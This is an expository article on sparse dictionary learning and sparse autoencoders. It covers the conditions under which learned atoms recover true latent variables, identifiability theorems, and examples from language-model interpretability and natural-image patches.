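# When sparse dictionary learning fails to recover interpretable latent variables

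## What sparse dictionary learning does and what it would mean to succeed

Sparse dictionary learning approximates each data point by adding together a few basic patterns in the right amounts. It learns these patterns from a large collection of data, such as small patches of photographs or documents turned into word counts. Each pattern is called an atom, the full list of patterns is the dictionary, and the amounts used for one data point are its code. Engineers use the method to clean up noisy images, fill in missing regions of photographs and process audio.

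For those jobs it hardly matters what the atoms are, as long as the sums are close to the data. A more ambitious use is to discover latent variables, which are quantities that lie behind the data but are not listed in it. Examples are the objects and light sources behind a photograph's pixels, or the topic behind a news story's word counts. A latent variable is a "true variable" if it helped to produce the data, or if a neural network computes with it. The hope is that each atom will match one true variable.

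### The model and the objective

Write a data point as a column of n numbers, x. For an image patch of 10 by 10 pixels, n is 100. The model is

x ≈ Wz

Here W is the dictionary, a table with n rows and m columns, and each column wᵢ is one atom. The code z is a list of m numbers, most of them zero, and zᵢ is the amount of atom i in the data point. Wz is the sum z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ. The dictionary is overcomplete when m is larger than n. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) gives typical sizes of 100 pixels per patch and 200 atoms, with perhaps ten atoms in use for any one patch.

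Only x is known at the start. Learning means choosing W, and a z for every data point, so that the following quantity is as small as possible on average:

‖x − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with every atom of length 1

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of the real point and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on the L1 norm of the code, |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|, and the number λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. L1 is used because it is easy to minimise and tends to push coefficients to exactly zero. Penalising L0, the number of non-zero coefficients, would be more natural, but minimising it exactly means searching through combinations of atoms, which is infeasible at scale. Mairal and colleagues point out that, inconveniently, no formula gives the number of atoms in use for a given λ.

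Without the condition on length, the penalty could be made almost zero without any coefficient becoming zero. Doubling every atom and halving every coefficient leaves Wz the same but halves the penalty, and this can be repeated indefinitely. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for fixing the length of the atoms. Mairal and colleagues cap the length at 1 for the same reason.

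### One data point, several exact codes

Take a plane, so n = 2, and three atoms: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and the diagonal w₃ = (0.71, 0.71). Now take the data point x = (1, 1). Each of these codes rebuilds it exactly, up to rounding:

| Code (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Atoms in use (L0) | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | 3 | 1.71 |
| (0, 0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |

Any mixture of the first code and the last also works, so there are infinitely many more codes. All of them have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is lowest for the code that uses only the diagonal atom.

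That answer is right if the third variable produced the point. If the first two variables were both active instead, the true code is (1, 1, 0), and the method has returned a sparser code that is wrong. Since x is the same in both cases, the method can't determine from x which one occurred. If the dictionary contained only w₁ and w₂, x would have a single code. The ambiguity comes from the extra atom, and real dictionaries have thousands of extra atoms.

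Even the winning code has a coefficient that is slightly too small. With the diagonal atom alone, the objective is (1.41 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1.41 − λ/2. For λ = 0.2, that gives 1.31 instead of 1.41. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give this shrinkage of every active coefficient as one reason for dropping the L1 penalty.

### From alternating steps to the sparse autoencoder

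Finding the atoms and the codes together is a hard optimisation problem, but finding either one is easy when the other is held fixed. The classical method therefore alternates between two steps. It first holds the dictionary fixed and solves for the best code of each data point. Then it holds the codes fixed and adjusts the atoms to lower the reconstruction error, shrinking any atom that has grown too long. It repeats these steps until little changes. Mairal and colleagues developed a version that takes in data points one at a time, and they proved that it converges to a stationary point, where the objective is locally flat but not necessarily at its minimum.

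A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that replaces the first step with a fixed formula. The formula, or encoder, multiplies x by a second learned table, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple rule that sets most of the results to zero. What remains is the code. A decoder then multiplies the code by W to rebuild x, usually adding a constant offset. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together, and afterwards a code costs one quick pass in place of an optimisation problem for every input. Three rules are common:

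- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest, with an L1 penalty in training to make the code sparse.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, which fixes L0 directly and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each atom its own learned threshold, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero, with a penalty on L0 itself.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that the threshold avoids a trade-off between two errors. When a variable is absent, the encoder's raw value for it is often small but still positive, and ReLU lets it through as a false positive. Shifting all the values down removes these false positives but makes every variable that is present look weaker than it is.

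### Why the method moved to neural networks

A network trained end to end learns its whole task at once, with no intermediate variables designed by hand. At each layer, an input produces a vector of numbers called an activation. Each number is the output of one neuron, and a neuron usually doesn't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

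Two ideas made this a dictionary learning problem, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out both. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, that an activation is a sum of directions, one for each concept, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The concepts may depend on the input in complicated ways; only the step from concepts to activation has to be a sum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the hypothesis as h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …, where h(x) is the activation for input x and ρⱼ(x) is the degree to which property j holds of that input. This is x ≈ Wz again, with the activation as the data point. Researchers define the hypothesis in different ways, and *The Linear Representation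 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses.

The other idea is superposition, which means storing more variables than there are dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, so reading off one variable picks up traces of others. Sparsity makes this interference rare. Shi and colleagues give the smallest case, two variables on a single number line, with one pushing the number to +1 and the other to −1. Reading positive values as the first variable and negative values as the second goes wrong only when both are active and cancel out. If each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, that happens on one input in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. A network given five variables to store in two dimensions kept only the two most important when the variables were nearly always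 active, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when they were rarely active.

If both ideas hold, activations are sparse sums over an overcomplete set of directions, as dictionary learning assumes. Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most n directions, so they cannot recover the full set.

Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published in 2022 by an AI safety company, described an early test. The researchers generated artificial activations from known directions, using twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained an SAE on the activations. To score the SAE, they found the atom closest in angle to each true direction and averaged the similarities. The match was close, somewhat to their surprise, but only within what they called a "Goldilocks zone" of λ, almost a factor of ten wide.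 When λ was too low, the SAE still reconstructed the data well but recovered the directions poorly. On a small language model, the results looked different enough from the artificial case that the researchers could not say whether they had found the model's variables.

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, made the more influential case a year later. They collected 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms, studying one with 4,096 most closely. One of its atoms responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training data but 81 per cent of the places where the atom is active. Deleting the atom's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. The group had tried classical solvers but preferred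 the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a solver might be "too strong" and recover variables that the network cannot read with its own, much simpler operations. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently pursued the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

Bricken and colleagues had no satisfactory metric for whether an SAE had worked. Instead, they inspected atoms by hand, checked how often each was active, measured reconstruction error and tested on toy models.

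### Four meanings of success

Success is hard to judge partly because it can mean at least four things: the dictionary reconstructs the data, its atoms point in the same directions as the true variables, its codes correctly indicate when each variable is active and how strongly, or people can understand what the atoms represent. Papers often switch between these meanings, though success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in the next.

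Reconstruction is the easiest to measure, usually as explained variance, the share of the data's variation that the reconstruction captures. It is also the easiest to achieve without learning the data's structure. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited atoms and only one active at a time. If the atoms are so dense that every data point has one beside it, reconstruction is perfect but the dictionary reveals no structure. Finite dictionaries can fail in a similar way. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on it. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions. More training would not necessarily help. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse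 Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) show that, for an idealised form of the reconstruction error, some dictionaries reach zero error without recovering any true variable.

The codes can be wrong even when the directions are right. At the point (1, 1) above, all three atoms could be true variables and the sparsest code could still use the wrong one. Shi and colleagues give a starker example, in which three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If all three variables are equally active, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none is active. No procedure can distinguish these two cases, even with the correct dictionary. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* also concludes, more generally, that exact reconstruction and a correct dictionary together do not ensure correct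 codes.

Even correct directions and codes may not be interpretable, because a network may compute with quantities for which people have no word. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards defining a feature as anything that a large enough network would represent with a dedicated neuron, a definition that doesn't require people to understand the feature. Tang and colleagues have to assume separately that each true variable corresponds to a concept people can interpret. A plausible label is also weak evidence that an atom matches a true variable. Gao and colleagues describe an atom that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score on a common automatic test, although the atom is inactive for most uses of the word.

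For a network, we can also ask whether it uses a variable at all and whether knowing about that variable helps with any task. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies of language models, treats recovery, interpretability, faithfulness to the network's computation and practical usefulness separately because success at one does not imply success at another.

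### What has to be true for atoms to match variables

The hope of recovery rests on six assumptions. Four are about the data and two are about how the researcher runs the method.

1. Few variables are active at once. The penalty favours short descriptions, so it misleads wherever the true description is long. Tang and colleagues prove their results for the limit in which each variable is almost always absent.
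2. The variables add. Two sounds in a room do, roughly. An object standing in front of another hides it, and the pixels are not the sum of the two.
3. The variables vary separately. If two always occur together, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, no method that learns only by reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Partial overlap, as between a general category and its members, causes subtler errors.
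4. Each variable has one direction. An atom can express more or less of something along a line. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs at least two dimensions.
5. The settings are correct. Someone has to choose the number of atoms and either λ or k, normally without knowing how many true variables exist. In Conjecture's experiments larger dictionaries needed larger values of λ, so the two could not be tuned one at a time.
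6. Training succeeds. Even if the best dictionary is the true one, training may stop somewhere else. Tang and colleagues construct a case with two variables and two atoms in which it can settle with one atom responding to both variables and the other never active.

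## When recovery is mathematically guaranteed

Mathematicians have used several of these assumptions to prove theorems that guarantee recovery. Some apply when the dictionary is known and only the codes must be recovered, and others apply when both must be recovered. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of guarantee code-level identifiability and the second dictionary identifiability.

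### Finding the code when the dictionary is known

A code is k-sparse if at most k of its coefficients are non-zero. If two k-sparse codes, z and z′, rebuild the same data point, then Wz = Wz′, so W(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If W maps no non-zero 2k-sparse vector to zero, the two codes must therefore be the same. This condition holds when every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent.

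The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them cancels to zero. The condition above amounts to a spark greater than 2k. The earlier example had three atoms in the plane: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal. No two are parallel, but the first two add up to 1.41 times the diagonal, so the spark is 3. That is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2, which is why the point (1, 1) had one code with two active atoms and another with only one. In n dimensions any n + 1 vectors are dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1, and unique codes are impossible once k is more than half of n.

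Spark has two drawbacks. For a large dictionary it is intractable to compute, and it ignores near misses: two codes count as distinct even if the points they rebuild differ by less than the noise. The restricted isometry property deals with the near misses. It holds at order 2k if, for every 2k-sparse vector v,

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Wv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for some δ below 1. Put z − z′ in place of v, and the left-hand inequality says that codes far apart rebuild points far apart. The property also helps with the search for the code. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites the classical result that if δ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41, minimising the L1 norm recovers the right code, and a bounded amount of noise causes only a bounded error. There is then no need to try every combination of atoms.

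Checking the property for a given dictionary would still mean testing every combination. For directions drawn at random, however, it holds with high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds some constant times k ln(m/k). Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate this for a million variables (m) with 100 active at once (k). The natural logarithm of m/k is 9.21, so k ln(m/k) is about 920 dimensions.

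### The price of reading variables off directly

The figure of 920 assumes a method that solves an optimisation problem for each input. A linear probe is much simpler. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two properties that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that activations are sums of directions, while linear accessibility means that linear probes can also read the variables back.

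Accessibility is the stronger claim because the interference from overlapping directions adds up. Keeping each overlap below ε/k is enough to keep the total error below ε whichever k variables are active, but this takes a number of dimensions that grows with k². Garg and colleagues prove that cleverer probes can't do much better, since the number of dimensions must still grow at least as fast as (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k). Adding a constant offset and an activation function to the probe barely changes this bound. For the same million variables, the formula gives 20,000 dimensions.

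Many language models have layers of about 4,096 dimensions, which is more than 920 but far less than 20,000. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the variables may be recoverable from such a layer, but not by a linear probe. But both figures omit the unknown constant multipliers in their formulas. A constant of 4.5 would raise the 920 above 4,096, so the comparison is better evidence of a gap between the two requirements than of where a particular model falls relative to them.

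The 20,000 is also a worst case, because it covers every combination of 100 variables, including those in which all the errors have the same sign. Vompa shows that for random directions and any one combination, the errors mostly cancel, and a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough with high probability. This number grows much more slowly than the worst-case one, but in the example it is still about 15,300. That figure comes from Vompa's formula for a sufficient number of dimensions, (2k/ε²) ln(2m/p), assuming that each variable is either 0 or 1, there is no noise, errors of up to ε = 0.5 are acceptable, and the probability p of failure may be 1 per cent.

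This matters for SAEs because their usual encoder, a set of linear probes followed by a threshold, is much closer to the more demanding kind of reading. Real directions are also not random draws. Vompa points out that variables that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This may help a network with familiar inputs, but it makes the two variables harder to tell apart in an unusual input, such as a text about Christmas in July.

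### Finding the dictionary from the data

The theorems below recover the atoms only up to their order, scale and sign, which no method can determine from the data.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proved the most general of the classical results. Suppose the true dictionary has m atoms and satisfies the spark condition, and the data contain enough points from every combination of k atoms. Then any dictionary of m atoms that reconstructs all the data exactly with k-sparse codes is the true one, regardless of which algorithm found it.

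The proof is short for k = 1. Each data point is then a multiple of a single true atom, and one point per atom, m in total, is enough to guarantee recovery. Any other dictionary that fits these points must have an atom parallel to each true atom. The same atom can't be parallel to two true atoms, because the spark condition rules out true atoms that are parallel to each other. Each of the other dictionary's m atoms is therefore a multiple of a different true atom.

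For k = 2, each data point lies on a plane spanned by two atoms. Points from one plane aren't enough to identify which two lines in it are the atoms. But the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 3 in a single line, which is atom 1. The combinations therefore have to vary. If variable 1 never occurred without variable 2, every plane containing atom 1 would also contain atom 2, and more data would not separate them.

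Covering every combination of atoms takes an enormous amount of data. One version of the theorem guarantees recovery with k + 1 random points from each combination of k atoms. With 200 atoms and ten in use, the sizes that Mairal and colleagues gave for image patches, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ combinations, so the guarantee calls for about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ points. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. The guarantee gives a sufficient amount of data, and much less may be enough in practice.

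Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, had already shown that far fewer data points suffice under stronger assumptions. They studied when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 objective, meaning that small changes to the atoms only increase the objective. They assumed that there are as many atoms as dimensions, that the atoms don't overlap much, and that each variable is active independently with a fixed probability and a normally distributed strength. About m log m data points are then enough, where m is the number of atoms, up to a constant that depends on the sparsity. This holds even if some of those points have many active variables.

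The objective has more than one local minimum where training could stop, and Gribonval and Schnass could not prove that all of them match the true dictionary. In two-dimensional experiments, they typically found no false minima when the data were sparse or the atoms overlapped little. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends the local result to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, the case that matters for superposition.

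In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) gave a guarantee for a practical algorithm. According to *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016), it was the first algorithm that provably solves the problem for some range of settings. This guarantee, too, requires that there be as many atoms as dimensions and that variables switch on independently. For n dimensions, the original proof required about n² log² n data points. *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) lowers this to about n log n for a modified version. Spielman and colleagues show that their algorithm fails once roughly √(n log n) variables are active at a time, which is about 185 for n = 4,096, ignoring constants.

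In both of these results, independence supplies the variety that Hillar and Sommer require explicitly, since no pair of independent variables always occurs together.

All the theorems so far assume that the researcher knows how many atoms to look for. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) relaxes this assumption. Suppose that activations are exact sums of at most k atoms from a well-behaved dictionary, and that every combination occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Then no other well-behaved dictionary can rebuild all the activations with fewer than k atoms per input. A well-behaved dictionary with fewer atoms in total can rebuild them only by using at least 2k atoms on some inputs.

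Peng and colleagues' second theorem covers dictionaries with too few atoms to represent every variable, as is probably true of most. They prove that any dictionary of m atoms whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every variable that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the variables outside the m most common. This holds if any two variables sometimes occur apart and the researcher has set k correctly. For example, suppose a tree usually appears beside a pavement. A single atom for the pair would save space, but representing the tree alone would then take a second atom meaning "without the pavement". Separate atoms for "tree" and "pavement" would also take two places in the dictionary, and they are more flexible.

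The guarantee can be weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common variable falls off as 1/i², a dictionary of 10,000 atoms is guaranteed to recover on the order of √10,000, or 100, variables. If the fall-off is slower, closer to 1/i, the guaranteed number hardly grows with dictionary size. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more variables than the bound guarantees.

Peng and colleagues also tested a consequence of the theorem on two large models that turn texts into vectors. If small dictionaries contain true variables, larger ones should contain them too. About 70 per cent of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 atoms had a match in each of five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 atoms. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of atoms matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis. This is hard to reconcile with the view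 that SAE atoms are arbitrary. But a match only required a cosine similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, and an error shared by every SAE would also count as a match.

### What changes with a sparse autoencoder

Most of the classical theorems don't specify how the codes are computed. An SAE computes them with a fixed encoder, which can introduce additional errors.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the best possible SAE in a simplified setting, where the encoder and decoder share one weight matrix and there are no biases or sparsity penalty. The true directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. In this setting, the best SAE's dictionary matches the true one, but its codes are still wrong.

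In Cui and colleagues' first example, three variables have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The contributions of the last two nearly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second variable, which is the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third seems absent. They call this feature shrinking, and its extreme form is feature vanishing. With three directions at 120 degrees to one another and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), so two of the three variables disappear.

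Some of this information is missing from the activation itself. In the first example, the code (0.5, 0.2, 0) reconstructs the activation exactly, and a method that favors sparse, non-negative codes would also return it. In the second, the encoder introduces further error. The code (0.4, 0.2, 0) reconstructs that activation exactly, and a solver limited to non-negative coefficients would find it, keeping two variables in the right order. The SAE's code keeps only one variable and reconstructs the activation only approximately.

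Recovery succeeds in the limit where each variable is almost always absent. Nearly every input that contains any variables then contains only one, so nothing interferes with it. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit, the true dictionary is optimal and the codes are correct, provided that no two true directions have a positive overlap. The true dictionary is also the only optimum if there are exactly as many atoms as variables. Their result for ordinary sparsity is less secure, because the proof argues that the loss is flat at the true dictionary, which doesn't by itself rule out a better dictionary.

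In an experiment with 200 variables in 20 dimensions, fewer variables activated the same atom when the variables were sparser, as the theory predicts. As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions where many variables overlap. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, this raised an automatic interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. Such scores are weak evidence that an atom matches a true variable, as the "stop" atom showed.

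Tang and colleagues' finding that error can be zero without recovering any true variable is compatible with Cui and colleagues' proof, even though both assume extreme sparsity, because the two results differ in the number of atoms. Tang and colleagues' idealised loss evaluates each variable separately, and it is zero whenever encoding and then decoding each true direction returns the same direction. With more atoms than variables, many dictionaries meet this condition. Their illustration has four true directions, and none of the learned atoms aligns with any of them.

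In a smaller case that can be checked by hand, the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has three atoms: (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each atom and sets negative results to zero. For the activation (1, 0), the code is (0.71, 0.71, 0), which rebuilds (1, 0). For (0, 1), the code is (0.71, 0, 0.71), which rebuilds (0, 1). Reconstruction is perfect up to rounding, but every atom is at least 45 degrees from both true directions.

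However, this false solution uses two atoms for a data point that needs only one, and its code has an L1 norm of 1.41, compared with 1 for the true code. A sparsity penalty, or a limit of one active atom, would therefore favour the true dictionary. The zero-loss theorem concerns only reconstruction error, so it doesn't establish how often a well-chosen sparsity constraint removes the false solutions.

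In Tang and colleagues' own benchmark, the constraint appears to matter a great deal. The benchmark has 1,000 variables, each active 1 per cent of the time, in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs have 16,000 atoms. A TopK SAE recovered 85 per cent of the variables. A ReLU SAE recovered none, and it used almost 2,800 atoms per input when only about ten variables were active. They also propose feature anchoring, a penalty that pulls some atoms towards correct directions, which must be known in advance. It raised the TopK SAE's recovery to 88 per cent.

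### An attempt to regain the guarantees

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, try to design an SAE to which the classical theory applies. Their goal is for two training runs on the same data to give nearly the same dictionary and codes, which is more modest than finding the true variables. Researchers can check whether the runs agree even on a real network, where the true variables are unknown. If two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, though agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

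Two encoders that use the same dictionary can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different atoms on some inputs. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has such an alternative. To exclude these cases, they use a weaker form of restricted isometry. It covers only the combinations of atoms formed by merging the active atoms of two observed data points, whereas the classical property covers every combination. The weaker property can be estimated from samples and added to the training objective as a penalty.

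Under this condition, if atoms appear in sufficiently varied combinations and at sufficiently varied strengths, two SAEs with low reconstruction error provably have nearly the same atoms and codes. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

The full design makes three changes to a TopK SAE. It allows negative coefficients, adds the isometry penalty, and replaces the one-pass encoder with one that refines the code over five steps. The tests used artificial data, built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and activations from Pythia-160M. In the table below, overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

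| Data | SAE | Reconstruction error | Cosine similarity of atoms between runs | Overlap of active atoms between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Artificial | Full design | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M | Full design | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, the changes restored almost perfect agreement, and the encoder was the deciding factor. Without the extra steps, the overlap was 0.49, while a classical solver using the same dictionaries reached 0.91. This is consistent with the dimension formulas, which require about 185 dimensions for a solver and about 2,000 for linear reading when 40 of 4,096 variables are active. The data had 768 dimensions, which is enough for a solver but too few for linear reading.

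On Pythia-160M, the full design had the lowest reconstruction error but was slightly less consistent across training runs than the plain TopK SAE. Allowing negative coefficients without the other two changes gave the most consistent results, with an overlap of 0.63, but somewhat higher reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to optimisation. Their theorem doesn't settle whether this is right, because its guarantee is strong only when reconstruction error is close to zero, and on Pythia it was not. Pythia's activations also may not be sparse sums, unlike the artificial data, which were constructed that way.

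Real data can break every condition that these guarantees rely on:

| Condition | Where it matters | What breaks it in real data |
|---|---|---|
| Data points are exact sums of atoms | The classical theorems and Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem | Objects that hide one another, noise, variables that need more than one direction |
| Few variables are active at once | All the guarantees; Cui and colleagues need almost one at a time | Crowded scenes, long passages of text that touch on many subjects |
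| Small groups of atoms are far from dependent | Unique codes, through spark or restricted isometry | Related variables with similar directions, opposed pairs that cancel |
| Variables occur in varied combinations | Finding the dictionary | General categories and their members, words that nearly always appear together |
| The data cover enough of these combinations | Finding the dictionary | Rare variables and rare pairings |
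| The researcher knows m and k | Hillar and Sommer's theorem; Peng and colleagues' result for small dictionaries needs only k | Nobody knows the number of true variables, and the number active changes from input to input |
| The encoder can compute the right code | SAEs | A one-pass encoder when many variables overlap |
| Training reaches a good minimum | Every practical method | False minima, such as Tang and colleagues' case of one atom for two variables |

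## Images: edges in place of objects

Sparse dictionary learning had its first famous success on photographs, even though they break several of these conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, traces SAEs back to experiments of the 1990s in which neuroscientists decomposed natural images and compared the results with cells in the visual cortex. Those experiments found edges but no objects, mainly because of how pixels combine.

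### Olshausen and Field's experiment

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex each respond to a bar or edge in one small part of the visual field, at one orientation and roughly one scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a preference for sparse codes could explain this. They took ten photographs of natural scenes, filtered them so that coarse variations in brightness would not dominate the error, and cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained 192 atoms on about 400,000 patch presentations. They tried three sparsity penalties, including L1, and got similar results.

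Nearly all the atoms became small, oriented, edge-like patterns, each in its own part of the patch. On average, an atom was 1.3 times as long as it was wide, while a simple cell's receptive field is about twice as long as it is wide. The reconstruction error was 10 per cent of the variance.

For comparison, they ran principal component analysis, which gave patterns spread across the whole patch, most of them unlike the receptive field of any known cell. That method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which carry too little information to reveal a line. The companion paper *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996) demonstrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. An artificial image that matched the picture's statistics for 3-by-3 blocks of pixels reproduced the lines, but one that matched its statistics for all pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart did not.

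Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images made by adding up known patterns, some of them overlapping, and it recovered the patterns. The method therefore works when images are sparse sums. It returned edges for natural photographs, which suggests that small patches of these photographs are close to sparse sums of edges.

A model of early vision needed edges, but an edge is only a trace of the variables behind a photograph, such as which object is there, how it is turned and where the light comes from. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels is too small to show most objects whole, and larger images are not simple sums either. According to *Biologically-inspired characterization of sparseness in natural images* (2017), rebuilding a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels to within 5 per cent of its energy takes about 2,048 edges on average. This code is very sparse, using only about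 0.02 per cent of the available coefficients, but it is still far longer than a list of the objects in the scene.

The method still works well on low-level structure. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) applies it to colours, each described by three numbers, and relates the atoms to the unique hues, the reds, greens, blues and yellows that look unmixed. *Sparse Dictionary Learning for Image Recovery by Iterative Shrinkage* (2025) uses it to restore images, where learned atoms tend to outperform predefined ones.

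### Why pixels break the additive model

When a pale branch of brightness 0.8 crosses in front of a dark one of brightness 0.3, the pixels where they cross have brightness 0.8, because the near branch hides the far one. Adding the two branches would give 1.1. A linear dictionary can remove the extra 0.3 only by changing the coefficients or using more atoms, and those atoms need not correspond to anything in the scene.

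To examine the effect of this mismatch, Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013) trained two models on the same natural image patches in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* In both models, each component is either present or absent. One model adds the components, while the other gives each pixel the value of the strongest component there, a rough approximation of occlusion. The additive model used seven to eight components per patch, and the other used four to five. The second model's components usually lined up with actual edges and corners, while the additive model's often did not. Standard sparse coding, which can also adjust the strength of each component, matched the visible parts worst.

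Reconstruction quality followed the opposite pattern. On four example patches, the normalised error was 0.08 to 0.12 for standard sparse coding, 0.37 to 0.47 for the additive model with all-or-nothing components, and 0.42 to 0.63 for the occlusion model. Four patches judged by eye are weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense because a model that can freely add and subtract many atoms can fit the pixels closely without identifying the parts.

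Lighting causes a different problem because it multiplies. The brightness of a matt surface is roughly the light falling on it times the fraction it reflects. If a shadow halves the light, a white wall falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and a grey door from 0.4 to 0.2. The shadow subtracts 0.4 from the wall but 0.2 from the door, so no fixed "shadow" atom can describe it. Light from separate lamps does add, so a photograph of a room under two lamps is the sum of the photographs under each lamp alone. But each of those photographs shows the whole room and changes when someone moves the furniture. Taking logarithms of the pixels turns the product of light and reflectance into a sum, but it doesn't solve occlusion.

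A coefficient can make a pattern brighter or fainter, but it cannot move it. If a bright dot in a row of four pixels moves one place to the right, the image changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0). As data points, these two images are at right angles, as if they were unrelated, and their average is two faint dots rather than one dot halfway between.

### Ten shapes in a hundred positions

For example, suppose a 50-by-50-pixel image consists of 100 tiles, each 5 by 5 pixels, with one of ten shapes in one tile and the rest black. Two variables, shape and position, describe each of the 1,000 possible images.

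The ideal dictionary would have 110 atoms, ten for shapes and a hundred for positions, but the images cannot be written as sums of a shape atom and a position atom. In such a sum, moving a shape from tile 1 to tile 2 would change only the position atom, so the pixels would change in the same way for every shape. The actual change depends on the shape, since moving a cross erases a cross from tile 1 and draws one in tile 2.

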